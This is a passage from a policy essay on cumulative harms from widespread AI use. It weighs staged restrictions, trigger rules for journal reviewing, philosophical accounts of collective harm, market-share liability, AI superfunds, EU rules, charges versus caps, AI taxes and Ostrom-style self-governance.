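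Waiting has value if people learn something in the meantime, so the dilemma doesn't prove that early restriction is right. Suppose a use of AI is worth 2 units a year for 20 years, so a permanent ban would forgo 40 units. There is a 50% chance that the use does harm, and that harm would total 100 units over the 20 years. A five-year study could settle whether it does harm, and the government would then ban the use if it did.

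| Choice | Expected loss if the first 5 years would do 10 of the damage | Expected loss if they would do 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban now | 40 | 40 |
| Never ban | 50 | 50 |
| Allow during the study, then decide | 20 | 45 |
| Allow at half the sites during the study, then decide | 22.5 | 35 |

In the third row, there is a 50% chance that the use is harmful, in which case society suffers the early damage (10 or 60) and gives up the remaining 30 units of benefit. In the fourth row, society suffers half the early damage but is certain to give up 5 units of benefit. Allowing the use and studying it is best if the harm starts slowly, but a limited rollout is best if most of the damage comes early. A limited rollout would also supply the comparison group that the study needs.

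Waiting for a study is useful only if someone funds the study and the government can still act on the results. If firms depended on the system so heavily by year five that a ban was politically impossible, allowing it during the study would have the same effect as never banning it.

The European Environment Agency examined how such decisions turned out in two reports called *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013). In one of the clearest cases, a British factory inspector described the harmful effects of asbestos in 1898, but Britain did not ban the last kind still in use until 1999. A chapter of the second report examined the opposite error, acting on a false alarm. Of 88 regulations or warnings that critics had called false alarms, it classified only four as real false alarms. One was the US response to swine flu in 1976, when the government vaccinated over 40 million people against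 a pandemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare nerve disorder.

The 88 cases suggest that people dismiss warnings as false alarms too readily. They don't show that most early warnings are correct, because many warnings that came to nothing were probably never disputed and so never reached the list. The histories of late action cover substances that had already turned out to be harmful, so they have the same weakness as tests of warning signals on past collapses. Both reports are good evidence that governments can ignore a sound warning for decades, but they don't show how likely the next warning about AI is to be sound.

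Disputes over the evidence also tend to hide disputes over policy. The essay on forever chemicals describes a 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences that urged agencies to estimate the size of a risk separately from deciding what to do about it, because officials may otherwise adjust the estimate to fit the decision they want. As a recent example, the essay gives a 2025 executive order that told the US nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk. According to the essay, the order cited no evidence for the change. The essay also reports that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader objected that ever more refined risk estimates can become a permanent excuse for delay.

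### A trigger rule for reviewers' time

A trigger rule answers part of Nader's objection, because people agree on the response before they know the result or who will lose by it. The rule also has to take effect automatically, which Canada's target fishing rate for northern cod did not.

Some harms are always present at some level, so an alarm that goes off whenever harm is present would never stop. Gomez and colleagues call these harms "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors such as signs of psychosis or mania. Some of these people would have had the symptoms without ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest copying banks, which accept a certain level of fraud losses and act when losses exceed it.

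For a slow decline, the baseline also has to stay fixed, or it will shift as it did in fisheries.

For the journals, a rule could look like this (the numbers are illustrative):

- **Indicator:** the share of review invitations that reviewers accept, averaged over six months and published twice a year.
- **Baseline:** the average for 2015 to 2019. If the journals ever revise it, they publish the results under both versions.
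- **First level, 5 points below the baseline:** an outside statistician has 60 days to check whether acceptance has fallen further in fields with more AI-written submissions.
- **Second level, 10 points below the baseline:** a limit on submissions per author starts the next month, unless the statistician has found that those fields fared no worse than the others.
- **End:** the limit lapses after a year unless the average is still at the second level.

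With monthly variation of 5 points, as before, a six-month average varies by only about 2. If nothing has changed, the chance of reaching the first level by accident is about 13% over ten years, which is acceptable because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. If acceptance has fallen by 5 points, the chance of reaching that level within a year is 75%. If acceptance declines steadily by 1 point a year, the rule would more likely than not trigger an investigation within four years. These figures assume that random variation in one month does not carry over into the next. If it does, false alarms will be more common.

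The second level depends on where the journals think reviewing would break down and how fast they can respond. Suppose they fear a breakdown at 15 points below the baseline, think the decline could speed up to 2 points a year, and expect a limit to take two years to work. They would lose another 4 points in that time, so the limit has to start by 11 points below the baseline. Setting the level at 10 points leaves a margin of one point, which is thin because nobody knows exactly where the breakdown would come.

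The word "unless" in the rule sets the burden of proof, so at the second level the limit goes ahead if the evidence about AI is unclear. Authors who submit many good papers could fairly object to that, and the journals might respond by setting a generous limit for a short time. Requiring proof that AI was the cause would avoid some unjustified limits, but judging by the detection figures, getting that proof could take a decade.

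Any such rule also gives people a reason to influence the indicator. An editor who dislikes the limit could invite only reviewers who always say yes, which would keep the acceptance rate high while wearing those reviewers out. The statistician should therefore also track how many people review each year and how many papers each takes on.

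## Assigning responsibility for a total that nobody caused alone

The journals in the last example could limit submissions without deciding whether any author had done wrong. Courts usually require a wrongdoer before they make anyone pay, and many people judge moral responsibility the same way. The Oxford Martin School's *Who is responsible for anti-microbial resistance?* (2017) distinguishes between causing a problem, deserving blame for it and having a duty to fix it. A doctor who treats blood poisoning with antibiotics adds slightly to resistance and deserves no blame, but may still have a duty to help slow its spread.

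### Acts that make no noticeable difference

One person who walks across a lawn at night leaves no visible mark, but the lawn would be ruined if everyone did it. *Thought experiment 11* (Edmonds, 2025) uses this example to introduce a harsher one, the philosopher Derek Parfit's harmless torturers. In Nefsky's version, from *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, a thousand people each turn up the dial of an electric shock machine by one notch. The victim ends in agony but can't feel the difference that any single notch makes. Each torturer can therefore claim that the victim would have suffered just as much without them.

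Parfit proposed that an act with no harmful effect of its own can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that jointly do harm. Nefsky objects that this doesn't explain which acts belong to the group. In Parfit's example of many torturers who each turn a dial slightly, any one of them could reply that his turn had no effect on the pain and so is not one of the acts that cause it.

Another philosopher, Christopher Kutz, would hold people accountable for the results of any project they knowingly join. If two friends have a picnic and one of them spreads the blanket over a gardener's flowers, both may owe the gardener an apology. This principle might cover the torturers, but Kutz acknowledges that many harms involve no joint project. Drivers who contribute to climate change are not working together, and neither are firms whose separate AI deployments wear out reviewers.

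In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) argues that people in these cases are wrong to think their acts cannot matter. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever customers have bought 25. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering the next order. On average, then, each purchase leads farmers to raise and kill one more chicken. If the chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of the meal, buying it is wrong, even though the purchase will probably have no effect.

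The torturers seem to escape this argument because no notch has even a small chance of causing noticeable pain. Kagan replies that such a case is impossible. The victim reports no pain when the dial is at zero and pain when it is at a thousand. If every setting felt the same as the one before, the victim's report could never change. At least one notch must therefore make a noticeable difference, and any torturer might be the one who turns it.

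By this standard, the thousand firms in the earlier example act wrongly, although each follows its own interest. Each deployment earns its owner 10 units and does 30 units of damage, and the total is still 30 when the damage is spread in portions of 0.03.

### When a buffer absorbs the effect

In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) objects that the chance of triggering a large effect can be much smaller than Kagan assumes, because unsold stock can act as a buffer between a purchase and the producer's decision. In his example, a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000. One extra sale could in principle cause him to print 5,000 more shirts. But if the chance that sales stand at exactly 18,000 is, say, one in a million, buying a shirt increases the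 expected number printed by only 0.005.

Real markets may have less of a buffer. *Counting Your Chickens* (Isaacs, Lerner and Russell, 2022) cites an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would produce about 760,000 more. The expected effects of those purchases must add up to that total, so they average 0.76 of a chicken each. Some purchases may have almost no effect, but then others must have more than the average effect. Shoppers rarely know which kind they are making, though someone who works at the store and knows its ordering policy might.

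A large buffer can make a group's actions ineffective, as well as an individual's. *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable?* (2020) points out that the strongest reasons for thinking one person's restraint is useless often apply to many people's restraint too. If the printer needs 2,000 more sales before he changes his output, 1,000 customers acting together have no more effect than one. Those customers do no harm together, so this is not a case of collective harm for which nobody is individually responsible.

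With AI, the buffer can sometimes be measured. In the queue example, one more letter added only eight hours to everyone else's combined wait while the office had time to spare, but 190 hours once it was near capacity. A sender who knows the office is near capacity can't plausibly say that one more letter makes no difference.

### Whether the duty falls on governments

In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) concludes that no defensible moral principle requires individuals to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions. On this view, driving an inefficient car for fun is like pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding, because the water adds to the flood but doesn't cause it.

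*It's Not My Fault* places the duty to act on governments. It compares climate change to an unsafe bridge that the government ought to repair. If the government doesn't, a citizen has no obligation to fill in one crack, even if the bridge would be safe once everyone had filled one. The citizen does have an obligation to press the government to make the repair.

One difficulty is that the same reasoning seems to excuse people from politics, since a single letter to a minister rarely changes a policy, just as a single drive rarely changes the climate. Also, if the bridge were about to collapse and everyone could easily fill a crack, many people would think that those who refused had failed to do their share.

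In *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?*, Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong (2018) defend the view against several objections, including the appeal to expected harm. But they claim only that people may emit "reasonable amounts" for their own enjoyment. That limit would matter for AI, because some users contribute far more than others, as when one person sends a single AI-written application and a company sends 100,000.

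Governments can act before this dispute is settled. Someone who thinks each small contribution is wrong can support a legal limit, and someone who agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong has an even stronger reason to want one. A limit can also apply to everyone in future without blaming anyone for the past. Lawsuits fit these cases less well because they make particular people pay for particular losses.

### Why victims struggle to prove their case

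A person who sues for an injury generally has to show that the defendant's act, or something the defendant controlled, caused it. The usual standard of proof is that this is more likely than not.

Suppose employers in a region normally dismiss 100 bookkeepers a year, and dismiss 130 in the year they adopt AI. If AI caused the increase, the chance that any particular dismissed bookkeeper lost their job because of AI is 30 in 130, or 23%. Without better evidence about individual cases, all 130 would fail to prove causation, even though 30 of them lost their jobs because of AI. If dismissals had risen to 210, the chance would be 52%, and all 210 might succeed on this point, including the 100 who would have lost their jobs anyway.

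The bookkeepers would also have to show that their employers had broken a legal duty. Replacing a worker with software is usually lawful, and so is submitting an accurate but dull paper to a journal. For most cumulative harms from AI, proving a breach of duty is probably as hard as proving causation.

### Market-share liability

American courts relaxed the rule on causation for victims of diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that doctors prescribed to prevent miscarriages. It could cause cancer in the patients' daughters, but the disease took at least 10 or 12 years to appear, and by then few families could tell who had made the pills. Judith Sindell knew her mother had taken DES, but about 200 companies had made it from the same formula.

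An older exception did not quite fit Sindell's case. In a 1948 case, two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, and one shot had hit his eye. Nobody could tell who had fired it, so the court held both liable unless one could prove the shot was not his. Both hunters were in court, whereas Sindell's appeal involved only five of the 200 companies, and perhaps none of the five had made her mother's pills.

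In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California adopted a new rule by a 4–3 vote. If a claimant sued companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug DES, each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market unless it proved that it could not have made the pills that caused the injury. One company had already left the case after showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born.

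The rule works better across many cases than in any single one. Suppose 1,000 women each win $1 million, and one company sold 30% of the pills. It would pay $300,000 to each woman, or $300 million in all. If its pills injured about 300 of them, that total roughly matches the damage it did. But the three dissenting judges objected that in any one case, a company might pay although it probably had nothing to do with the injury.

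Kagan rejects a similar way of dividing responsibility for deciding what someone ought to do. Suppose five people together save 25 lives, but four of them would have been enough. If each gets credit for five lives, the fifth person seems right to stay even when they could leave and save someone else. This objection has less force in court, where judges are dividing damages for harm that has already happened.

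*Write This Down* (Page, 2019) reports that American courts disagreed about whether to adopt market-share liability. Missouri's highest court rejected it. In 1989, New York's went further than California's and held that a company could be liable for its share even if it clearly had not supplied the claimant's pills. The rule requires products to be interchangeable, as DES pills were. AI deployments mostly aren't interchangeable, since a translator and a spammer may use the same model equally often with very different effects.

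DES differs from a cumulative harm in a more basic way. Each daughter's injury came from one company's pills, but the court had no record of which company's. If 100 publishers together exhaust the same reviewers, even perfect records would show only that each contributed a little. The California court also justified its rule by saying that negligent companies, rather than an innocent victim, should bear the cost. Sindell alleged that the companies had failed to test the drug adequately and ignored evidence of its dangers. Careful AI users who add to a harmful total have done nothing comparable.

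The court refused to hold a whole industry liable for following a common safety standard. It noted that the leading case for such liability involved six makers of blasting caps, and that the judge in that case had warned against applying it to an industry of countless small producers. AI users far outnumber the 200 makers of DES, so a court that wanted to apply either rule to AI would probably have to start with the few companies that develop the leading models.

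### The proposed AI superfund

Legislators can make contributors pay without requiring each victim to sue. Vermont did this for climate change in 2024. Its law requires companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of greenhouse gases over about twenty years to pay a share of the state's climate costs. New York's version aimed to collect $75 billion over 25 years, according to CT Mirror (2026). Supporters call these laws climate superfunds, after the federal programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste.

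In *Building an AI Superfund*, Frazier (2024) suggests a similar law for AI. If AI led to more cyberattacks, developers would pay part of the public cost of recovering from them. If it caused widespread unemployment, the companies that had contributed most to it would help pay for retraining and support. Frazier argues that the prospect of having to pay might persuade companies to adopt AI more gradually.

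Such a law would need a fair way to divide the cost. Frazier thinks this may be easier than it sounds because a few companies dominate the market, but a company's market share can differ from its share of the job losses. Suppose a state spends $100 million on retraining. Developer A has 80% of AI users, but Developer B's product accounts for half of the jobs lost. Dividing the cost by users would charge A $80 million, while dividing it by jobs lost would charge A at most $50 million. This problem doesn't arise with carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it.

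Frazier also identified legal doubts about the climate laws. The laws charge companies for conduct that was lawful at the time, so a court might find that they punish companies retroactively or deny them due process. He advised supporters of an AI superfund to watch how those laws fared.

On 31 August 2026, in the first ruling on the substance of a climate superfund, federal judge Brenda Sannes held that the Clean Air Act overrides New York's law. Barclay Damon's *NDNY Strikes Down NYS Climate Superfund Law* (2026) quotes her description of the law as seeking damages for the "cumulative impact of conduct that has occurred simultaneously" almost everywhere. Her description also fits a cumulative harm, and it explains why a single state may be the wrong body to recover the cost.

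Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) adds that the judge found that charging foreign producers would interfere with federal control of foreign policy. Vermont's law faces a separate challenge under the same appeal court's precedent. Holland & Knight (2026) expected New York to appeal and noted that the US Supreme Court planned to hear a related case on 5 October 2026.

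The Clean Air Act would not block an AI superfund, but the federal government raised other objections to both states' laws. *The Pending Fate of Climate Superfund Statutes* lists its arguments that the states were regulating conduct outside their borders and interfering with interstate and foreign commerce. The New York court did not need to decide these points, but they could cause trouble for a state that tried to charge a California developer for the effects of a model people use worldwide. A law passed by Congress would avoid most of these difficulties, though it would still have to settle how to divide the charges.

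Holding someone liable after the damage is done may also be too late. Ramakrishnan (2026) calls liability "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" as the sole way of governing the most advanced AI, and notes that society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. Ramakrishnan argues that government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' work beforehand.

### Environmental reviews that counted the total

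The US environmental regulations of 1978 required federal agencies to consider a project's "incremental impact" added to the effects of everyone else's actions before approving it.

Considering the combined harm from all sources, rather than only what one project adds, could change a decision. The Federal Aviation Administration approved a replacement airport near Zion National Park in Utah after finding that it would add little noise compared with the old one. In 2002 a federal appeals court sent the decision back, ruling that the agency had to consider the noise from all flights over the park, including sightseeing tours and traffic from other airports, because even a small addition might matter if the park was already noisy.

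The requirement had limits even when it was in force:

- An agency that had studied the damage properly could still approve the project. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the underlying act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action".
- Most decisions never got a detailed review. The Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the regulations, estimated that agencies handled about 95% of them through exemptions for types of action that they had judged in advance to be harmless, both individually and together.
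- From 2005 the Council let agencies account for past actions by describing the current state of the environment, without listing what had caused it. This saved a great deal of work, but it could hide how much people had already lost, as the shifting baseline did in fisheries.

The Council has since removed these regulations. The act still requires agencies to consider a project's reasonably foreseeable effects, but it doesn't mention cumulative ones. Whether an agency considers cumulative effects now depends largely on its own procedures.

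The Supreme Court also made omissions harder to challenge. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, a lower court had faulted the environmental review of a Utah crude oil railway for neglecting the extra drilling and refining the railway might encourage. The Supreme Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of such separate projects, and told judges to defer to agencies on how far a review should extend. Agencies may still add a railway's own pollution to existing pollution, which is a slightly different matter, but courts are now less likely to reject a review for leaving out the total.

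A similar rule for AI would need a decision to apply to, but most firms can adopt AI without anyone's permission. Governments could start with their own purchases. For example, a ministry could be required to report how many other public bodies already rely on the same model before buying a system to assess benefit claims. The local soil districts of 1937 had the legal power to go further, by limiting what farmers did as well as studying it.

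### Systemic risk in EU law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sorts most AI systems by their intended use. It bans a few practices and places strict requirements on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A hiring system counts as high-risk whether one employer uses it or 10,000 do, so the classification doesn't address the harm that comes from many employers relying on the same model. The number of users matters mainly when the European Commission, the EU's executive branch, considers adding a use to the high-risk list.

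The act has a separate category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It defines systemic risks as those "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affect the EU market because of a model's reach, or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The effect must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model.

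Some slow, cumulative harms could meet this definition, since it doesn't require a sudden event. A model that gradually distorted many users' beliefs might qualify. A flood of form letters probably would not, because a much weaker model can write those too, which means the risk isn't specific to advanced capabilities.

The official code of practice, published in 2025 to help developers comply, concentrates on more dramatic dangers. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, which could include cumulative harms. But each developer assesses its own models. If 20 developers' models each wrote 5% of the AI-written papers that overwhelmed journals, each developer could reasonably report that its contribution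 was small.

The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, covers slow harms more clearly. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take steps to reduce them. Those risks include "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. A platform can add up the effects of ordinary use across all its users because it holds the records. Nobody has to do the same across platforms, although a board of national regulators publishes a yearly report on the most common risks. The act applies to AI mainly where a large platform or search engine uses it.

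Enforcement has mostly concerned other duties. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and restricting researchers' access to data. A preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 came closer to addressing a cumulative harm. The Commission said the company had not adequately assessed how features such as endless scrolling might damage users' well-being, a complaint that can succeed even if no single video is harmful. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act only on 2 August 2026.

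### Voluntary commitments in the United States

In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, which promised to test their models for "societal risks" and support research on those risks, giving bias, discrimination and threats to privacy as examples. That wording could cover cumulative harms, but the companies did not promise to measure or limit the combined effect of their products. A company could keep all these promises while its customers and its rivals' customers together sent employers more job applications than anyone could read.

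## Caps, charges and rules made by users

A regulator or a journal can restrict a harmful total without finding anyone at fault. It can charge for each act and let people decide how much to do, or it can cap the total and let people work out how to stay within it. People who share a resource can also make such rules themselves.

### Whether to set a price or a quantity

If a regulator knew everything, it could get the same result from a charge or a limit. For example, it could bring submissions down to 100,000 a month with either the right charge or a limit of 100,000. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the choice matters when the regulator has to guess how much people would lose by cutting back. If the guess is wrong, a charge produces the wrong total, while a limit makes the total certain but may be far too strict or too loose.

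Suppose a large network of journals estimates that, at 100,000 papers a month, one more paper is worth $100 to its author and does $100 of damage by using up reviewers' time. A charge of $100 per paper and a limit of 100,000 papers a month then both look right. The value of an extra paper falls by $2 for every additional thousand, but the journals may have misjudged that value by $40 in either direction.

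Under the charge, authors submit 120,000 papers if papers are worth $40 more than the journals thought, and 80,000 if they are worth $40 less. Under the limit, they submit 100,000 either way. The best number depends on how fast the damage rises. The table shows the first case; the losses are the same in the second.

| Rise in damage per paper, for each extra thousand papers | Best number of papers | Monthly loss with the charge | Monthly loss with the limit |
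|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 116,000 | $20,000 | $320,000 |
| $8 | 104,000 | $1,280,000 | $80,000 |

In general, the advantage of the charge is

σ²(c − d)/(2c²)

where σ² is the variance of the error in the estimated value, c is how fast the value of an extra paper falls, and d is how fast the damage from an extra paper rises. The charge is better when c is larger than d. Limits therefore suit damage that rises steeply near a threshold, such as Weitzman's example of a river that is about to become unfit for swimming. Charges suit damage that rises gently when nobody knows what compliance will cost.

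Uncertainty about the damage affects the choice between a cap and a charge only when it is correlated with uncertainty about the value. For example, a cap becomes more attractive if authors are keenest to submit in the months when reviewers are busiest. A charge becomes more attractive when users differ widely in how much they gain, because those who gain least drop out. In the earlier example, 400 firms gained 50 each from a deployment, 600 gained 10, and each deployment did 30 of damage. A charge of 30 would stop the 600 and leave the 400, without the regulator needing to know which firms were which.

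Newell and Pizer found in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty* that the choice between a charge and a limit still depends on the relative slopes of marginal costs and benefits when damage builds up over decades. They estimated that a charge on greenhouse gases would bring several times the expected net benefits of a limit. One year's emissions add little to what is already in the air, so the damage from an extra tonne hardly depends on that year's total. The same would be true of an AI harm that accumulates slowly, until it nears a threshold. A government could reasonably start with a charge and add a limit later.

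Weitzman considered only a charge at a fixed rate. In the second row of the table, a charge that rose by $8 with every thousand papers would lead authors to submit the best number, 104,000. This is practical only if authors can see the current charge before they submit.

Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, considers a regulator that knows the average harm per use but not which users cause most of it. If the regulator wants the best result in the worst case, it should cap each person's use, because the people most willing to pay a charge might also do the most harm. A uniform charge can be better if the regulator knows that the keenest users do less harm per use than others. So a journal that suspects its most prolific authors of sending the weakest papers has good reason to prefer a cap on each author's submissions to a uniform fee.

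### What an AI tax could measure

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys what governments could tax. Some of the options are taxes on tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, or on use of an API, the connection through which other software uses a model.

| What the tax measures | Who would pay it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens or API use | Customers, through the company that provides the model | Misses most training, and models that firms run themselves |
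| Purchases of computing time | Firms that rent data-centre capacity | Misses firms that own their data centres |
| Electricity and water at data centres | Data-centre operators | Hard to separate AI from other computing |
| Profits above a threshold | Large AI companies | Does not discourage any particular harm |

Whoever is legally required to pay the tax may pass the cost on to others. This can be useful if higher prices reduce a harmful use, but it may also burden small companies or poorer users.

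A tax on tokens would be a poor way to control most of the cumulative harms described so far, because tokens measure how much AI people use rather than what that use depletes. Suppose a job application takes 1,000 tokens, and a charge of $1 would discourage careless ones. That would require a tax of $1,000 per million tokens. A programmer whose AI agent used 10 million tokens to repair some software would then owe $10,000. Charging for each application directly would be far better.

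Faivre and Cen think taxes may suit some harms badly even if someone could measure them. A price on discrimination or the loss of privacy suggests that a company may violate people's rights as long as it pays. Misinformation is hard to tax because nobody can easily trace its effects to particular outputs.

Taxes have practical advantages. Governments already have offices that collect and audit them, and the US Congress can pass a tax bill with a simple majority, while most other bills need more. The revenue can pay for oversight or compensate people who lose out. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

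Large AI companies can also lobby for exemptions that suit them. A tax on all training, for example, would discourage small firms from adapting models to their own needs, which would help the companies that sell ready-made ones. If a tax is high, companies may move their computing to another state or country. A tax on customers is harder to escape by moving, but it gives them a reason to run open-weight models on their own machines.

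### The case for taxing automation

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Falk and Tsoukalas, makes the most detailed argument for a particular AI tax. Laid-off workers have less to spend, so a firm that automates reduces other firms' sales as well as its own.

With the paper's illustrative values, scaled to a wage of $100 per task, AI does a task for $30 and saves the firm $70. The dismissed worker recovers $30 of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales for each automated task. If seven equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses only $5 of those sales and its rivals together lose $30.

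Fitting AI to a task costs nothing for the easiest task and $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates a task if this costs less than $65, which is what the firm saves by automating the task minus its own lost sales, so it automates 65% of its tasks. The firms would together earn the most if each automated 35%. Each would then gain about $6.13 per task compared with no automation, averaged over all its tasks, instead of the $1.63 it gains at 65%. A tax of $30 on each automated task would make every firm stop at 35%.

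Falk and Tsoukalas compare this with other policies:

- A profit tax doesn't change the decision. A firm that pays 25% still keeps 75 cents of every dollar it gains by automating.
- A universal basic income supports people who lose their jobs, but it adds the same amount to demand however much firms automate.
- Retraining and giving workers a share of profits both reduce the problem without removing it.
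- An agreement among firms would work only if all of them joined, and each could earn more by breaking it.

One objection is that workers may find new jobs. In the model, if displaced workers ended up better paid than before, firms would automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that displaced workers have usually suffered large, lasting losses, but accept that AI has not yet displaced workers on the scale their argument requires.

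A stronger objection is that the model treats money as lost when it isn't spent in the industry. People may spend it elsewhere or invest it, and a central bank can often offset weak spending by cutting interest rates. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that adding other industries would make the problem worse, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them. That is possible, but their model has only one industry, so it can't show how large the effect would be.

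In the basic model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, and weaker demand lowers the price, so customers gain some of what firms lose. The 35% figure is the level that maximizes the owners' profits, and it leaves out this gain.

The tax would also be hard to collect. Officials would have to count automated tasks, and a new company that used AI from the start would have no dismissals to count. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll and purchasing records. They also admit that a tax in one country could push automation abroad unless several countries acted together or taxed imports. The paper gives a good reason to look for falling profits in industries where many competitors automate at once, but it is a weak basis for choosing a tax rate now.

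### Limits on submissions, tasks and shared models

Institutions can also set rules at the point where AI use causes harm. Most of the rules below have little or no track record with AI, so this section compares them mainly by how they would work.

| Rule | What it protects | Who enforces it | How people could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on submissions per person | Readers' time and fair access to it | The journal or agency | False names, or co-authors who take turns |
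| Fee per submission | Readers' time | The journal or agency | Sending work to places that charge nothing |
| Refundable deposit | Readers' time, mainly from weak submissions | The journal or agency, with an outside appeal | Polishing weak work until it passes the first check |
| Work reserved for people | Skills and training | An employer or professional body | Using AI secretly |
| Limit on reliance on one model | Independent judgements | A regulator or a public buyer | Products with different names built on the same model |

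A cap on each person's submissions doesn't limit the total, as arXiv found when submissions rose in the first month of its cap. A cap on the total would, but someone would have to decide who got the places. If journals shared them out according to past publications, they would protect established authors from newcomers, much as free fishing quotas protected existing boat owners.

A deposit separates good work from bad better than a fee does. Suppose a journal takes $50 and returns it if an editor judges the paper worth reviewing. An author with an 80% chance of passing expects to lose $10, while one with a 5% chance expects to lose $47.50. A $50 fee would cost both authors the same. Deposits also work against people who use false names, since they must pay a deposit under each name. But some researchers can't spare $50, so the journal could waive their deposits. A journal that keeps forfeited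 deposits also earns more by rejecting papers, so it could give that money to an unrelated charity instead.

To preserve skills, a hospital might require trainee doctors to read some scans without AI, but this could harm patients if the trainees missed something. It would be safer for trainees to record their own judgement before AI checks it. Patients would keep most of AI's benefit and trainees would still get the practice, though the hospital would lose some of the time AI could have saved. Supervised exams without AI would show whether trainees had done the work.

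A regulator that wanted more varied hiring decisions could forbid any one model from screening more than, say, 30% of applicants in a region. The cap would achieve little if the permitted models made the same mistakes. The regulator would do better to send the same test applications to every tool and count the suitable applicants whom all of them rejected. Even then, some employers would have to use a less accurate model, so the regulator should check that applicants as a whole would gain.

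Rules that count papers or trainees have the advantage of not needing to define AI. Faivre and Cen warn that definitions based on a model's size or training soon become outdated, and that companies will redesign their products to fall just outside them. A journal's cap on papers applies whichever model wrote them, including an open-weight model on a laptop abroad. Weitzman also noted that a regulator may find it much cheaper to check whether someone has met a standard than to measure exactly how much damage they do.

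Caps can become outdated. A limit of two papers a month may be generous now but far too low once a good researcher with AI can produce ten. A cap should rise with the capacity to review papers, and it should expire unless the institution renews it.

Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that when several governments separately regulate a shared harm, each should still choose between a charge and a limit by comparing the slopes of its own marginal costs and marginal benefits. But a government that counts only the harm within its borders will probably set its charge too low or its limit too high.

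### Adapting instead of restricting

Some people would prefer no restrictions. A limit rations scarce capacity and prevents useful work, whereas better tools and procedures can increase capacity. If AI can check a paper's references and rerun its code, improving the checking may make more sense than turning papers away. More capable AI might also do less damage per use.

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* supports part of this argument. In its model, a more capable AI system can lead a firm to deploy less AI, because firms often give such systems wider access to data, which makes a break-in more damaging. Limiting what each system can reach removes much of the problem and makes wider use worthwhile. The paper cites an IBM report in which 97% of organisations that had suffered an AI-related security incident lacked proper access controls. A separate survey found that 74% of organisations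 gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. These figures suggest that organisations could improve access controls a lot without restricting AI use.

However, firms may not make these improvements voluntarily. In the earlier example, a thousand firms each gain 10 and do 30 of damage. Suppose each could buy a safeguard for 3 that cut its damage to 2. If all of them bought it, each would end up 5 ahead instead of 20 behind. But a firm that bought it alone would pay 3 and save itself only 0.028, because the other firms would receive almost all the benefit. A rule could require the safeguard, or a charge equal to the damage could give each firm a reason to buy it, since the safeguard would cut the firm's bill from 30 to 2.

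Adaptation depends less on rules when whoever pays for it also benefits, as when a journal buys software to check its own submissions. It is also a sensible first step when damage heals quickly, because little is lost if it fails. When damage heals slowly or is close to a threshold, better AI may arrive too late, and a temporary limit can allow more time to develop it.

### Ostrom's eight principles

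The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems whose users had made their own rules, some of which had lasted for centuries. Hardin had thought shared resources needed private owners or outside control. Ostrom identified eight features that successful systems tended to share. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) adapts these features to resources that go into AI, such as data and computing power. They can also guide groups that want to protect something from AI use, such as journals that share reviewers.

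| Principle | What the journals could do |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | List the member journals and the people who review for them |
| Rules that fit local conditions and match what people take with what they give | Ask authors to review two papers for each one they submit |
| Users can help to change the rules | Let authors and reviewers vote on limits |
| Monitors answer to the users | Have an auditor chosen by members publish how many review invitations people accept |
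| Penalties grow with the offence | Start with a warning, and ban only repeat offenders |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | Have a panel decide appeals within two weeks |
| The government accepts the users' right to organise | Get assurance that competition law allows the agreement |
| Large systems have several layers | Let each research field set its limit, with a joint body for authors who work in several |

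These features describe systems that lasted. They don't prove that a new group will succeed by copying them.

Some of the principles fail when users are anonymous. The journals can't tell who belongs to the group, and an author they ban can return under another name. Requiring a verified identity would help, but it would exclude people with good reasons to hide theirs, whereas deposits would work without identity checks.

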